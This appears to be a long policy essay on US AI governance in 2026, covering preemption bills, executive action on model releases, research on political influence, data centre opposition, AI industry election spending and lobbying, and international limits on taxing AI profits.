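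A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid the second problem but not the first. A three-year limit is a fair compromise only if federal officials start enforcing the new rules promptly, because states would lose some protections immediately. The draft would at least let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. States could also still tax AI companies' profits or insure displaced workers, because neither policy regulates how companies develop models.

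In July, some of the same representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Hawley called it "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

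By September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted to postpone the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards. But the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" bill on household electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

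Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who thinks the Senate is moving too slowly, has asked the candidates for majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation ready on their first day. In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to end debate on most bills and 11 to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) argues that the threat of a veto will push Congress towards light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, but the vote counts support his argument unless the president changes position.

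Hickenlooper also proposes a select committee on AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, prefers a joint committee of both chambers. A committee with its own experts could help Congress notice problems sooner, but it wouldn't remove any of the vetoes. It could also work out of public view, and voters would then have trouble finding out who blocked a popular proposal. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises Schumer for holding much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023.

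### Safety laws don't pay displaced workers

Nearly all these laws and bills aim to make AI safer or fairer. Even if a safety law prevented a disaster, the median household could still end up poorer. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes measures on AI's effects on workers, but the main provisions of the narrower bill that followed do not deal with jobs. Hawley and Senator Mark Warner have proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI, which would give the government better information but would not pay anyone.

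Legislators have perhaps given safety more attention because it looks more urgent, costs taxpayers less and has more support across parties. But in the United States, taxes and transfers face lower procedural obstacles. Democrats could use budget reconciliation to send the president a bill funding wage insurance without any Republican votes in the Senate, though the president could still veto it.

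Congress can also act fast when losses are sudden and widespread. In March 2020 it passed its main pandemic relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. A slow rise in AI job losses would probably not produce the same urgency, especially if employers mostly stopped hiring young people and laid off few staff.

Unemployment insurance pays eligible workers without a new vote, so how fast legislatures act matters most for new taxes, wealth funds and payments to people current programmes don't cover.

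### When presidents act first

In early June 2026, days before the House group published its draft, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

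The government acted within days, while bills on the same subject were still waiting for a vote. That speed would matter a great deal if a model really could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids. A legislature that meets for only part of the year can't decide on each new model, so some agency needs emergency powers.

But Congress wrote the export-control laws to govern what leaves the country, and it has never debated when officials may stop a company from releasing a model. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike or might punish one for political reasons. A better law would let an agency delay a release for a few weeks, require the agency to publish its reasons, and let the company appeal to a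 court.

Executive orders also may not outlast the president who signs them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

Presidents have much less power to act without Congress on sharing AI's gains, because the US Constitution gives Congress control of taxes and spending. Trump tried to impose broad tariffs under an emergency law, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow it. No president could create a sizable wealth fund or a basic income by executive order. If Congress stays deadlocked, the United States could end up with fairly strong control over AI models and no new help for people who lose work.

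### Do legislatures follow the middle class or the rich?

The best-known evidence that US policy ignores ordinary people comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side major interest groups took. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

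The table gives their estimates of how strongly each group's preferences predict the outcome, first alone and then after accounting for the other two.

| Group | Alone | With all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income people seem to get what they want only because richer people often want it too. Gilens and Page found that support among middle-income people made almost no difference once they accounted for what other groups wanted. When one in five affluent people supported a change, it happened about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when four in five did.

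The two income groups usually agree, which makes it hard to tell with this method which group influences policy. Bashir (2015) notes that their preferences have a correlation of 0.78, even after a correction for survey error. He tested the method on artificial data in which he had set each group's influence. When he gave the middle-income group a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it as close to zero in over a fifth of trials.

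The rich and the middle class took opposite sides on only 185 questions. Bashir found that the middle class got its way on 87 of them (47 per cent) and the rich on 98, a difference of 11 policies in about two decades. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also conclude in *When do the Rich Win?* that the rich win only slightly more often, and that their victories don't consistently move policy to the right.

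But these win rates don't prove that the groups have equal influence. The government made the proposed change in only 33 per cent of cases, so anyone who opposes change usually wins by default. When the groups disagreed, middle-income people opposed change more often than the affluent did, so some of their 87 wins probably required no influence. Bashir has shown that Gilens and Page can't support their claim that middle-income people have near-zero influence, but the affluent probably still have more.

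The data also can't measure the influence of the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to what two teachers earn than to what a technology founder earns. The political scientist Peter Enns makes this point in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), although he agrees that influence probably rises steeply above that level.

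Researchers have since found a similar pattern in Europe, where private money plays a smaller part in elections. *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2018) found that German policy follows the preferences of richer citizens more closely than those of the poor. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, which covers about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries over nearly 40 years, also found that governments more often adopt policies that the rich support. It found little evidence that high inequality, weak campaign finance rules, weak unions or low turnout explain this gap. Limiting political donations might therefore not close it on its own.

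Studies of how governments tax and spend are more encouraging. In rich democracies, the middle class has kept a fairly stable influence over redistribution even as market incomes have become more unequal. The two kinds of research can both be right, because a government can reject many popular proposals while keeping a large welfare state that most people want.

On AI policy, the ordinary affluent may be allies of the middle class. Many people at the 90th percentile of income live on salaries from law, software or finance, which AI threatens directly, so they have good reason to want insurance against losing a job. They and the middle class are more likely to disagree with the owners of AI companies than with each other, especially over taxes on capital, and the research offers little evidence about who wins those disputes.

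The bias towards leaving things as they are could be a bigger obstacle than the gap between income groups. In the Gilens and Page data, when at least 80 per cent of middle-income people supported a change, it happened only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when the same share of the affluent did. If AI policy follows the same pattern, letting the government block dangerous AI systems, which 80 per cent supported in Verasight's poll, has only about an even chance of becoming law within four years.

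### Data centres as a test

The clearest contest so far between AI companies and voters is over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. People object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise, the loss of farmland and generous tax breaks. They also point out that the buildings provide few lasting jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that building a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but running it takes only about 50. In exit polls reported by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

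Local officials responded first. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project after crowded public meetings. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members after the council approved a $6 billion data centre. The same month, Maine's legislature voted to pause large new data centres, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

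National politicians offered less. In March 2026 the White House got large technology companies to promise to pay for the power their data centres need. The promise is voluntary, and six months later Congress was still considering its weak measure on electricity costs.

Many of these local decisions mainly help people living near the site. A town that rejects a data centre keeps its water and avoids the noise, but its electricity bills may go up anyway, because power prices depend on demand across a region. The independent monitor for PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for 2025–26. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it. If a company moves its data centre to another town on the same grid, households in both towns face the same increase. The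 second town may also be poorer and less able to resist.

Since July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator has required large new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. If a company reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40, it pays for 85. This makes other customers less likely to be left paying for power lines that nobody needs.

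Voters have influenced data centres because the buildings need land, water and local permission, and residents know which council member to blame. People who lose work to AI have none of these advantages. They live in many places, their employers don't need a permit to stop hiring, and only a national legislature can pass most of the taxes that would pay for their support.

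## How do organised interests shape AI policy, and is it capture?

AI companies and their investors have a lot of influence over policy, but nobody has yet shown that they have captured it in the strict sense. They spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections and did badly in the close races. They probably gain more from lobbying and from officials' dependence on them for information than from election spending. Unions, professions and safety campaigners are also organised, and their aims don't always match the median household's interests.

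### Why small groups organise better than large ones

Suppose a rule is worth a total of $1 billion a year to five AI companies and costs America's roughly 130 million households the same amount. Split evenly, that is a gain of $200 million a year for each company and a loss of less than $8 for each household. If $10 million of lobbying raises the chance of getting the rule by ten percentage points, a single company can expect to gain $20 million a year from it, so it would be willing to pay the full $10 million itself. A household would save less than $8 a year even if it could stop the rule by itself, so it has little reason to try.

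The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the households rarely organise, even though together they have as much at stake. People benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed to it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Large groups usually need to offer people something extra to join and stay, such as the legal help that a union gives only to its members.

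George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit because politicians need the votes and money that industries can offer. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more of the lorries and lower where lorries competed more directly with railways.

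Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups' positions predict US policy, even after accounting for public opinion, fits this theory. But the theory does not always hold. In 1980 Congress deregulated road haulage over the objections of both the haulage companies and the industry's main union. Large groups can also win when people are angry enough to pay attention, as they are about data centres. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

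### A strict test for capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's test for capture requires an investigator to define the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately caused the move.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold federal money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) describes the order as a gift to industry lobbyists and a defeat for campaigners who had spent years pushing for state laws. The first part of the test is whether the order harmed the public. People can reasonably disagree about that, as they do about preemption generally, but the case that it did is fairly strong because Congress had not passed a national rule to replace the state laws that might be lost. The order also clearly moved policy towards what many AI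 companies wanted.

The order is a plausible but unproven case of capture. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's early spending on the incoming administration produced clear "returns" in influence. But a president who already favoured deregulation and wanted to beat China might have signed the same order without any donations. Six months later, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which is hard to reconcile with the industry being in full control.

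### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 experts how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss, and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academics, and nine mentioned how companies manage the information officials receive. Seven thought officials defer to the industry because of its status, and seven pointed to its influence over the media. The experts worried most about ending up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others.

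These interviews took place before the industry's big election spending began, and they record what 17 people believed, not how often a tactic worked. Their emphasis on agenda-setting is still useful because if a company persuades ministers never to consider a tax, researchers have no vote or draft law to examine.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for the AI industry's tactics. Seven experts drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two members of the team then labelled the mechanisms in each article separately and settled their disagreements, which left 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, followed by breaches or doubtful readings of existing law. In 49 of the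 articles, they also found an argument that justified the industry's behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had compiled because the articles dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports, mostly from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The labels also involve a lot of judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

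Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. By Carpenter's standard, most of their 27 mechanisms are only ways a company might achieve capture. Some, such as ignoring copyright law, are not even that, because breaking a rule doesn't necessarily change it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied one possible route of influence, the written comments that US federal agencies normally invite on a draft rule and have to consider before making it final. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies send officials so much technical material that nobody else can compete. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

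The study found little evidence that comments alone are a means of information capture. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups included 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations, including companies, campaign groups and universities, made over half of all self-citations.

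The study carefully examines what people send to regulators, but citation counts are a poor measure of influence. If a company tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, officials can't find that information in a journal, and they may give it more weight than a letter with 30 references. Companies may also leave the legal argument to their trade associations, whose comments cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies' own. Tran and colleagues could not test the comments' effect because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

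Research on other industries is mixed. Several studies found that businesses have more influence than others over final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to study than lobbying because groups have to report most of it. Much of it goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

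Two networks of super PACs account for most of the AI money in politics. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its other large donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife.

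The rival network, Public First, favours tighter rules. Brad Carson, who criticised the House's draft law on preemption, helps to lead it, and Anthropic is an important backer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

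Most of the $250 million that many reports gave as the spending total for the midterms was cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $170 million, while AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two industries share some donors. According to Americans for Financial Reform, Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have funded both Leading the Future and Fairshake, the largest crypto network. Some totals cover more industries, such as the $294 million in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, which also includes Big Tech and online betting firms.

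Combined figures for crypto and AI spending give a misleading picture of how successful it was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the groups' side lost nine of the 12 competitive races with crypto or AI spending that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent about $64 million of the losing total trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Excluding that race, the groups spent more on the winning side than on the losing side.

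### How the AI money did

More than a quarter of the AI money went into a single Democratic primary, in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI models. Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the support from three AI groups at nearly $19 million. Leading the Future kept out the candidate it disliked most, but Bores lost narrowly to another supporter of regulation, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

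Elsewhere, both networks' candidates won most of their primaries. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, after New York's vote, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face their primaries; Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

A group can easily inflate such a record by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of the 93 races it spent in. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

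A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, though, and money may matter most there. New York's 12th district is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect chose its representative. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm helped three candidates win crowded primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the group paid for nearly half of the advertising for one of them. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's vote in a US general election. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

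The AI groups seem to have reached a similar conclusion, or to have noticed how unpopular they were. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table shows AI money in some of the closer contests, excluding any crypto money.

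| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mainly from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
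| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. These losses show that a few million dollars could not rescue a candidate in a bad year, but not that AI money hurt the candidates it was meant to help, since Republicans did badly across the country. Annie Andrews, the Democrat in South Carolina, turned the issue against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline".

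### Influence without winning elections

AI companies may lose less influence from these results than the headlines suggested. A group that gives to a safe incumbent may earn a hearing from that member, even though the money doesn't change who wins. Members from safe seats tend to stay in Congress for years, often long enough to lead committees.

The threat of campaign spending can influence legislators even when no money is spent. A House member who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might avoid sponsoring a similar bill. Fairshake's spending in 2024 helped make it a threat of this kind, and the next year Congress passed a major law that the crypto industry wanted. White argues that Brown's victory in Ohio has made legislators less afraid of such spending. They may become less afraid of AI spending too, since the attack on Bores made him better known, but Leading the Future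 still has just over $20 million in the bank.

The American political system also favours those who want to block new laws. A company that opposes a new tax needs only one veto player on its side, while the national law that Leading the Future wants would have to get past all of them. The midterms therefore probably hurt the group's campaign for preemption more than they hurt the industry's ability to stop new taxes.

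Companies can also influence policy without going through Congress. The executive order against state AI laws came almost a year before the midterms. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. That is over $100 million more than the AI groups spent on congressional races. Some of the difference is money that the super PACs still hold or spent on running costs, and some paid for campaigns that don't count as election spending.

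Organised interests may influence most households least visibly by choosing which issues get debated. Both networks campaigned mainly over safety rules and state laws, and people with a financial stake in AI companies paid for much of the campaign on each side. A voter who followed the fight over Bores would have learned a lot about whether the government should test AI models, but very little about who should pay to support workers who lose their jobs.

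AI companies' election spending may simply have failed. In June, Fortune (2026) concluded that the companies had got very little in return for their money across 35 elections. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. If politicians now expect voters to punish them for taking AI money, the companies have wasted more than $79 million. The new Congress's votes on preemption and on help for displaced workers will be a better test of the companies' influence than the election was.

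### When regulation protects the biggest companies

Some people who worry about capture conclude that governments should regulate AI less, because safety rules often have fixed costs that weigh more on small companies. A $2 million yearly audit would cost 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it keeps competitors out.

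*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who know little about a technology turn to the people who understand it best, most of whom work for the dominant companies. Laws written in a hurry may then suit those companies. This is a reasonable worry about AI, since officials already depend on companies to tell them what the leading models can do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from AI companies and from every profession that AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and journalists. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, which weakens the claim that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals. The split in the midterms also weakens that claim, as OpenAI's president paid for a campaign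 against strict rules and Anthropic's chief executive paid for one in favour of them.

Anthropic might gain from rules that its competitors would find harder to follow. Its leaders might also believe what they say about the dangers of AI. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart. Carpenter's test also doesn't depend on motive alone, because a rule that helps Anthropic could also help the public.

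The risk of entrenching large companies is a good argument for simple rules with a size threshold, like the one in the House's draft AI law. It is a much weaker argument against taxing and redistributing. A start-up pays no profits tax until it makes a profit, and wage insurance doesn't give an AI company an advantage over its rivals. Having no rules isn't neutral either, since the experts in Wei and colleagues' study listed a lack of regulation among the possible outcomes of capture.

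### Unions, professions and safety campaigners

Olson's reasoning applies to workers as well as companies. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, and the contract they won the next year restricts automation at the ports. The contract protects a well-organised group from sudden job losses. If it makes the ports less efficient, everyone who buys imported goods pays a little more, but hardly anyone will campaign over a few dollars a year.

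Licensed professions can do something similar through legislation. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. The ban protects patients from bad advice, and it also protects therapists from cheaper competition. People who can't afford a therapist may be worse off under it, depending on how good the AI is. As AI improves, more rules will probably have both effects, and legislators will need to revisit those they justified by the weaknesses of earlier systems.

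Unions differ from most interest groups because they can represent a large share of the population. But in the United States, so few private-sector workers now belong to one that unions mostly represent particular trades. A retail worker whose employer stops hiring has no one to represent them when AI policy is negotiated.

Safety campaigners don't usually stand to profit from the rules they propose, so their influence isn't regulatory capture as Carpenter defines it. Anthropic's support for Public First makes that distinction less clear. Campaigners' priorities can differ from the median household's. Legislatures have limited time, and work on rare catastrophes leaves less of it for unemployment insurance. Campaigners would reply that preventing a disaster protects everybody's income, which is true if the danger is as large as they think.

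### Remedies and how well they work

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, finding independent funding for AI research, requiring more transparency, and giving civil society groups better access to officials. Birhane and colleagues list similar measures, drawn partly from campaigns against the tobacco and drug industries. Neither team tested whether its proposals would reduce capture of AI policy, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

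The case for public expertise is perhaps the strongest. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied US state legislatures and the model bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group with business backing. He found that states whose legislators had less time and fewer staff were more likely to copy the bills. This is a correlation, but the explanation is convincing, because a legislator with no researchers has good reason to use a finished draft. Governments could also pay someone to represent the people Olson expected to stay silent. Most US states already have an official advocate who argues for households when electricity companies ask for higher prices, and households don't have to join or donate to be represented. A similar office could argue for displaced workers when an agency writes rules about AI.

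Disclosure is cheaper, but the present rules are weak. The AI group Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny, and a watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Voters seem to use information about who funds advertisements. In survey experiments, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group did less damage when people learned who had paid for it. However, disclosure does little about private meetings and doesn't limit how much anyone can spend.

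Campaign Legal Center wants to go further and overturn the legal framework that followed *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision allowing companies to spend without limit on independent political advertising. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states that had to drop their bans on such spending after the ruling with states that had never had one. They estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about four percentage points, so money appears to matter in elections that few people follow closely. But overturning the decision would require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court, and neither looks likely soon.

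Limits on moving between government and industry have a mixed record. Connections are worth money. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a private job can make officials work harder. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined firms that defend companies had, on average, enforced the law more strictly.

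A long ban on joining the industry would also make it harder for government bodies to hire people who can test advanced models, which they already struggle to do. A better rule would let engineers move but stop them from lobbying their old colleagues for a year or two. Officials who own part of a company they oversee are a simpler problem, because a government could require them to sell their shares without losing anyone's expertise. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry in their 100 articles, and in four of them the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

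## How far can one country act alone?

A country acting alone can tax what its residents earn and buy, and it can spend the money as it likes. It is much less able to tax profits that companies record in other countries, and it can't make foreign companies or governments keep supplying it with advanced AI. The United States and China have the most freedom to act alone because the leading AI companies are based there, while poor countries have the least.

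### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that no country can fully have deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy all at once. Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, calls this the "political trilemma of the world economy". Under full integration, borders would no longer get in the way of trade or investment. By democracy he means that everyone can vote and that governments respond to organised groups of citizens. A country can choose any two of the three:

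- **Integration and self-government.** Governments compete for investors by keeping taxes low and rules light. Elections continue but decide less. Rodrik borrows the journalist Thomas Friedman's name for this, the "golden straitjacket".
- **Integration and democracy.** Voters elect global institutions that can tax and regulate a global market.
- **Self-government and democracy.** Countries limit integration. For about three decades after the Second World War, governments cut many tariffs but kept controls on flows of money, and Western Europe built large welfare states.

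Suppose voters in a mid-sized country want a 40 per cent tax on AI profits to support people who lose their jobs. In the golden straitjacket, their government drops the idea because companies would move their profits abroad. A global government could impose the tax everywhere. A country that limits integration could make companies pay the tax as a condition of selling there, and accept that some might stop selling there.

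The main objection is that integration is not all or nothing. Palley (2021), in *National Policy Space*, argues that countries choose how far to open up, what to open up to, and under which rules. Free movement of profits, for example, limits a government's ability to tax them far more than free trade in cars does. Palley also separates formal sovereignty, the right to decide, from effective sovereignty, the ability to control what happens. A government that signs a treaty on minimum taxes gives up some formal sovereignty but may gain effective sovereignty. A country can also lose effective sovereignty without changing anything itself, because its policies may work less well when other countries open up further.

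Rodrik accepts part of this. In 2000 he already thought the world was far from fully integrated, and in a later reply to critics, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, he says that countries have plenty of room for their own policies as long as they don't try to remove every cost of trading across borders. Aizenman and Ito (2020), in *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, tested the idea with indexes of globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy for 139 countries from 1975 to 2016. They found a trade-off among all three in developing countries, but only between globalisation and national sovereignty in industrialised ones. The result depends on how they measured concepts as hard to quantify as sovereignty, but it fits Palley's view that integration doesn't have to weaken democracy. For AI policy, the useful question is therefore which taxes and rules a country can still enforce.

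### How companies move profits

Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion of subscriptions in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. After costs of $600 million, it has a profit of $400 million and should owe $100 million in tax. But a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent tax owns the legal rights to the company's model, and the local branch pays that subsidiary $360 million a year to use it. The branch therefore reports a profit of only $40 million and pays $10 million in tax, while the subsidiary pays $18 million. This arrangement cuts the company's total tax from $100 million to $28 million without moving any engineers or customers.

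Tax rules require the branch to pay what an unrelated company would have paid for the same rights. But nobody sells exclusive rights to a leading AI model on an open market, so officials have no obvious price to compare the payment with.

Small countries have the most to gain from low corporate tax rates. A country whose own companies earn $2 billion loses $400 million if it cuts its tax from 25 to 5 per cent. If the cut attracts $100 billion of foreign profits, it collects $5 billion on them. A large country that did the same would lose far more on the companies it already taxes, but its government may still feel forced to cut the rate somewhat to keep profits at home.

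The global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD and began to apply in 2024, aims to limit this competition. It covers groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and sets a floor of 15 per cent in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that somewhere, governments can collect the difference in this order:

1. The low-tax country can charge its own top-up tax.
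2. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money.
3. If that country doesn't either, others where the group operates can.

In the example, the tax on the subsidiary's $360 million rises from $18 million to $54 million. The company's saving on each dollar it shifts falls from 20 cents to 10. But the country where the customers live still gets only $10 million, unless the company stops shifting profits because the saving is smaller.

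The rules also exempt some profit, based on a company's payroll and physical assets in each country. Negotiators wanted to spare companies with real operations there. For assets such as data centres, the exemption began at 8 per cent of their value and will fall to 5 per cent by 2033. At the final rate, a company with $50 billion of data centres in a low-tax country could earn $2.5 billion there each year without paying top-up tax, saving up to $375 million. AI companies have more physical assets than earlier software companies did, so they can benefit more.

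### What the minimum tax has achieved

The global minimum tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate income tax, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. The estimate comes from OECD research by Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, who compared groups just above the tax's €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The groups above the threshold paid higher effective rates, with little sign that they invested less or employed fewer people.

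This is good evidence about companies near the threshold, but weaker evidence about the largest technology companies, which have more money to shift and better tax lawyers. It also covers only one year. The OECD had earlier projected gains of $155 billion to $192 billion a year. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, concludes that the tax costs too much for the modest sum it raises. The shortfall is large, although the projection was for the tax once fully established and Michel writes for the Cato Institute, which favours low taxes.

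In separate modelling, the OECD (2026) expects profit shifting to be 23 to 45 per cent lower with the tax than without it, even allowing for the exemption that US companies have since won, so more than half of it would continue.

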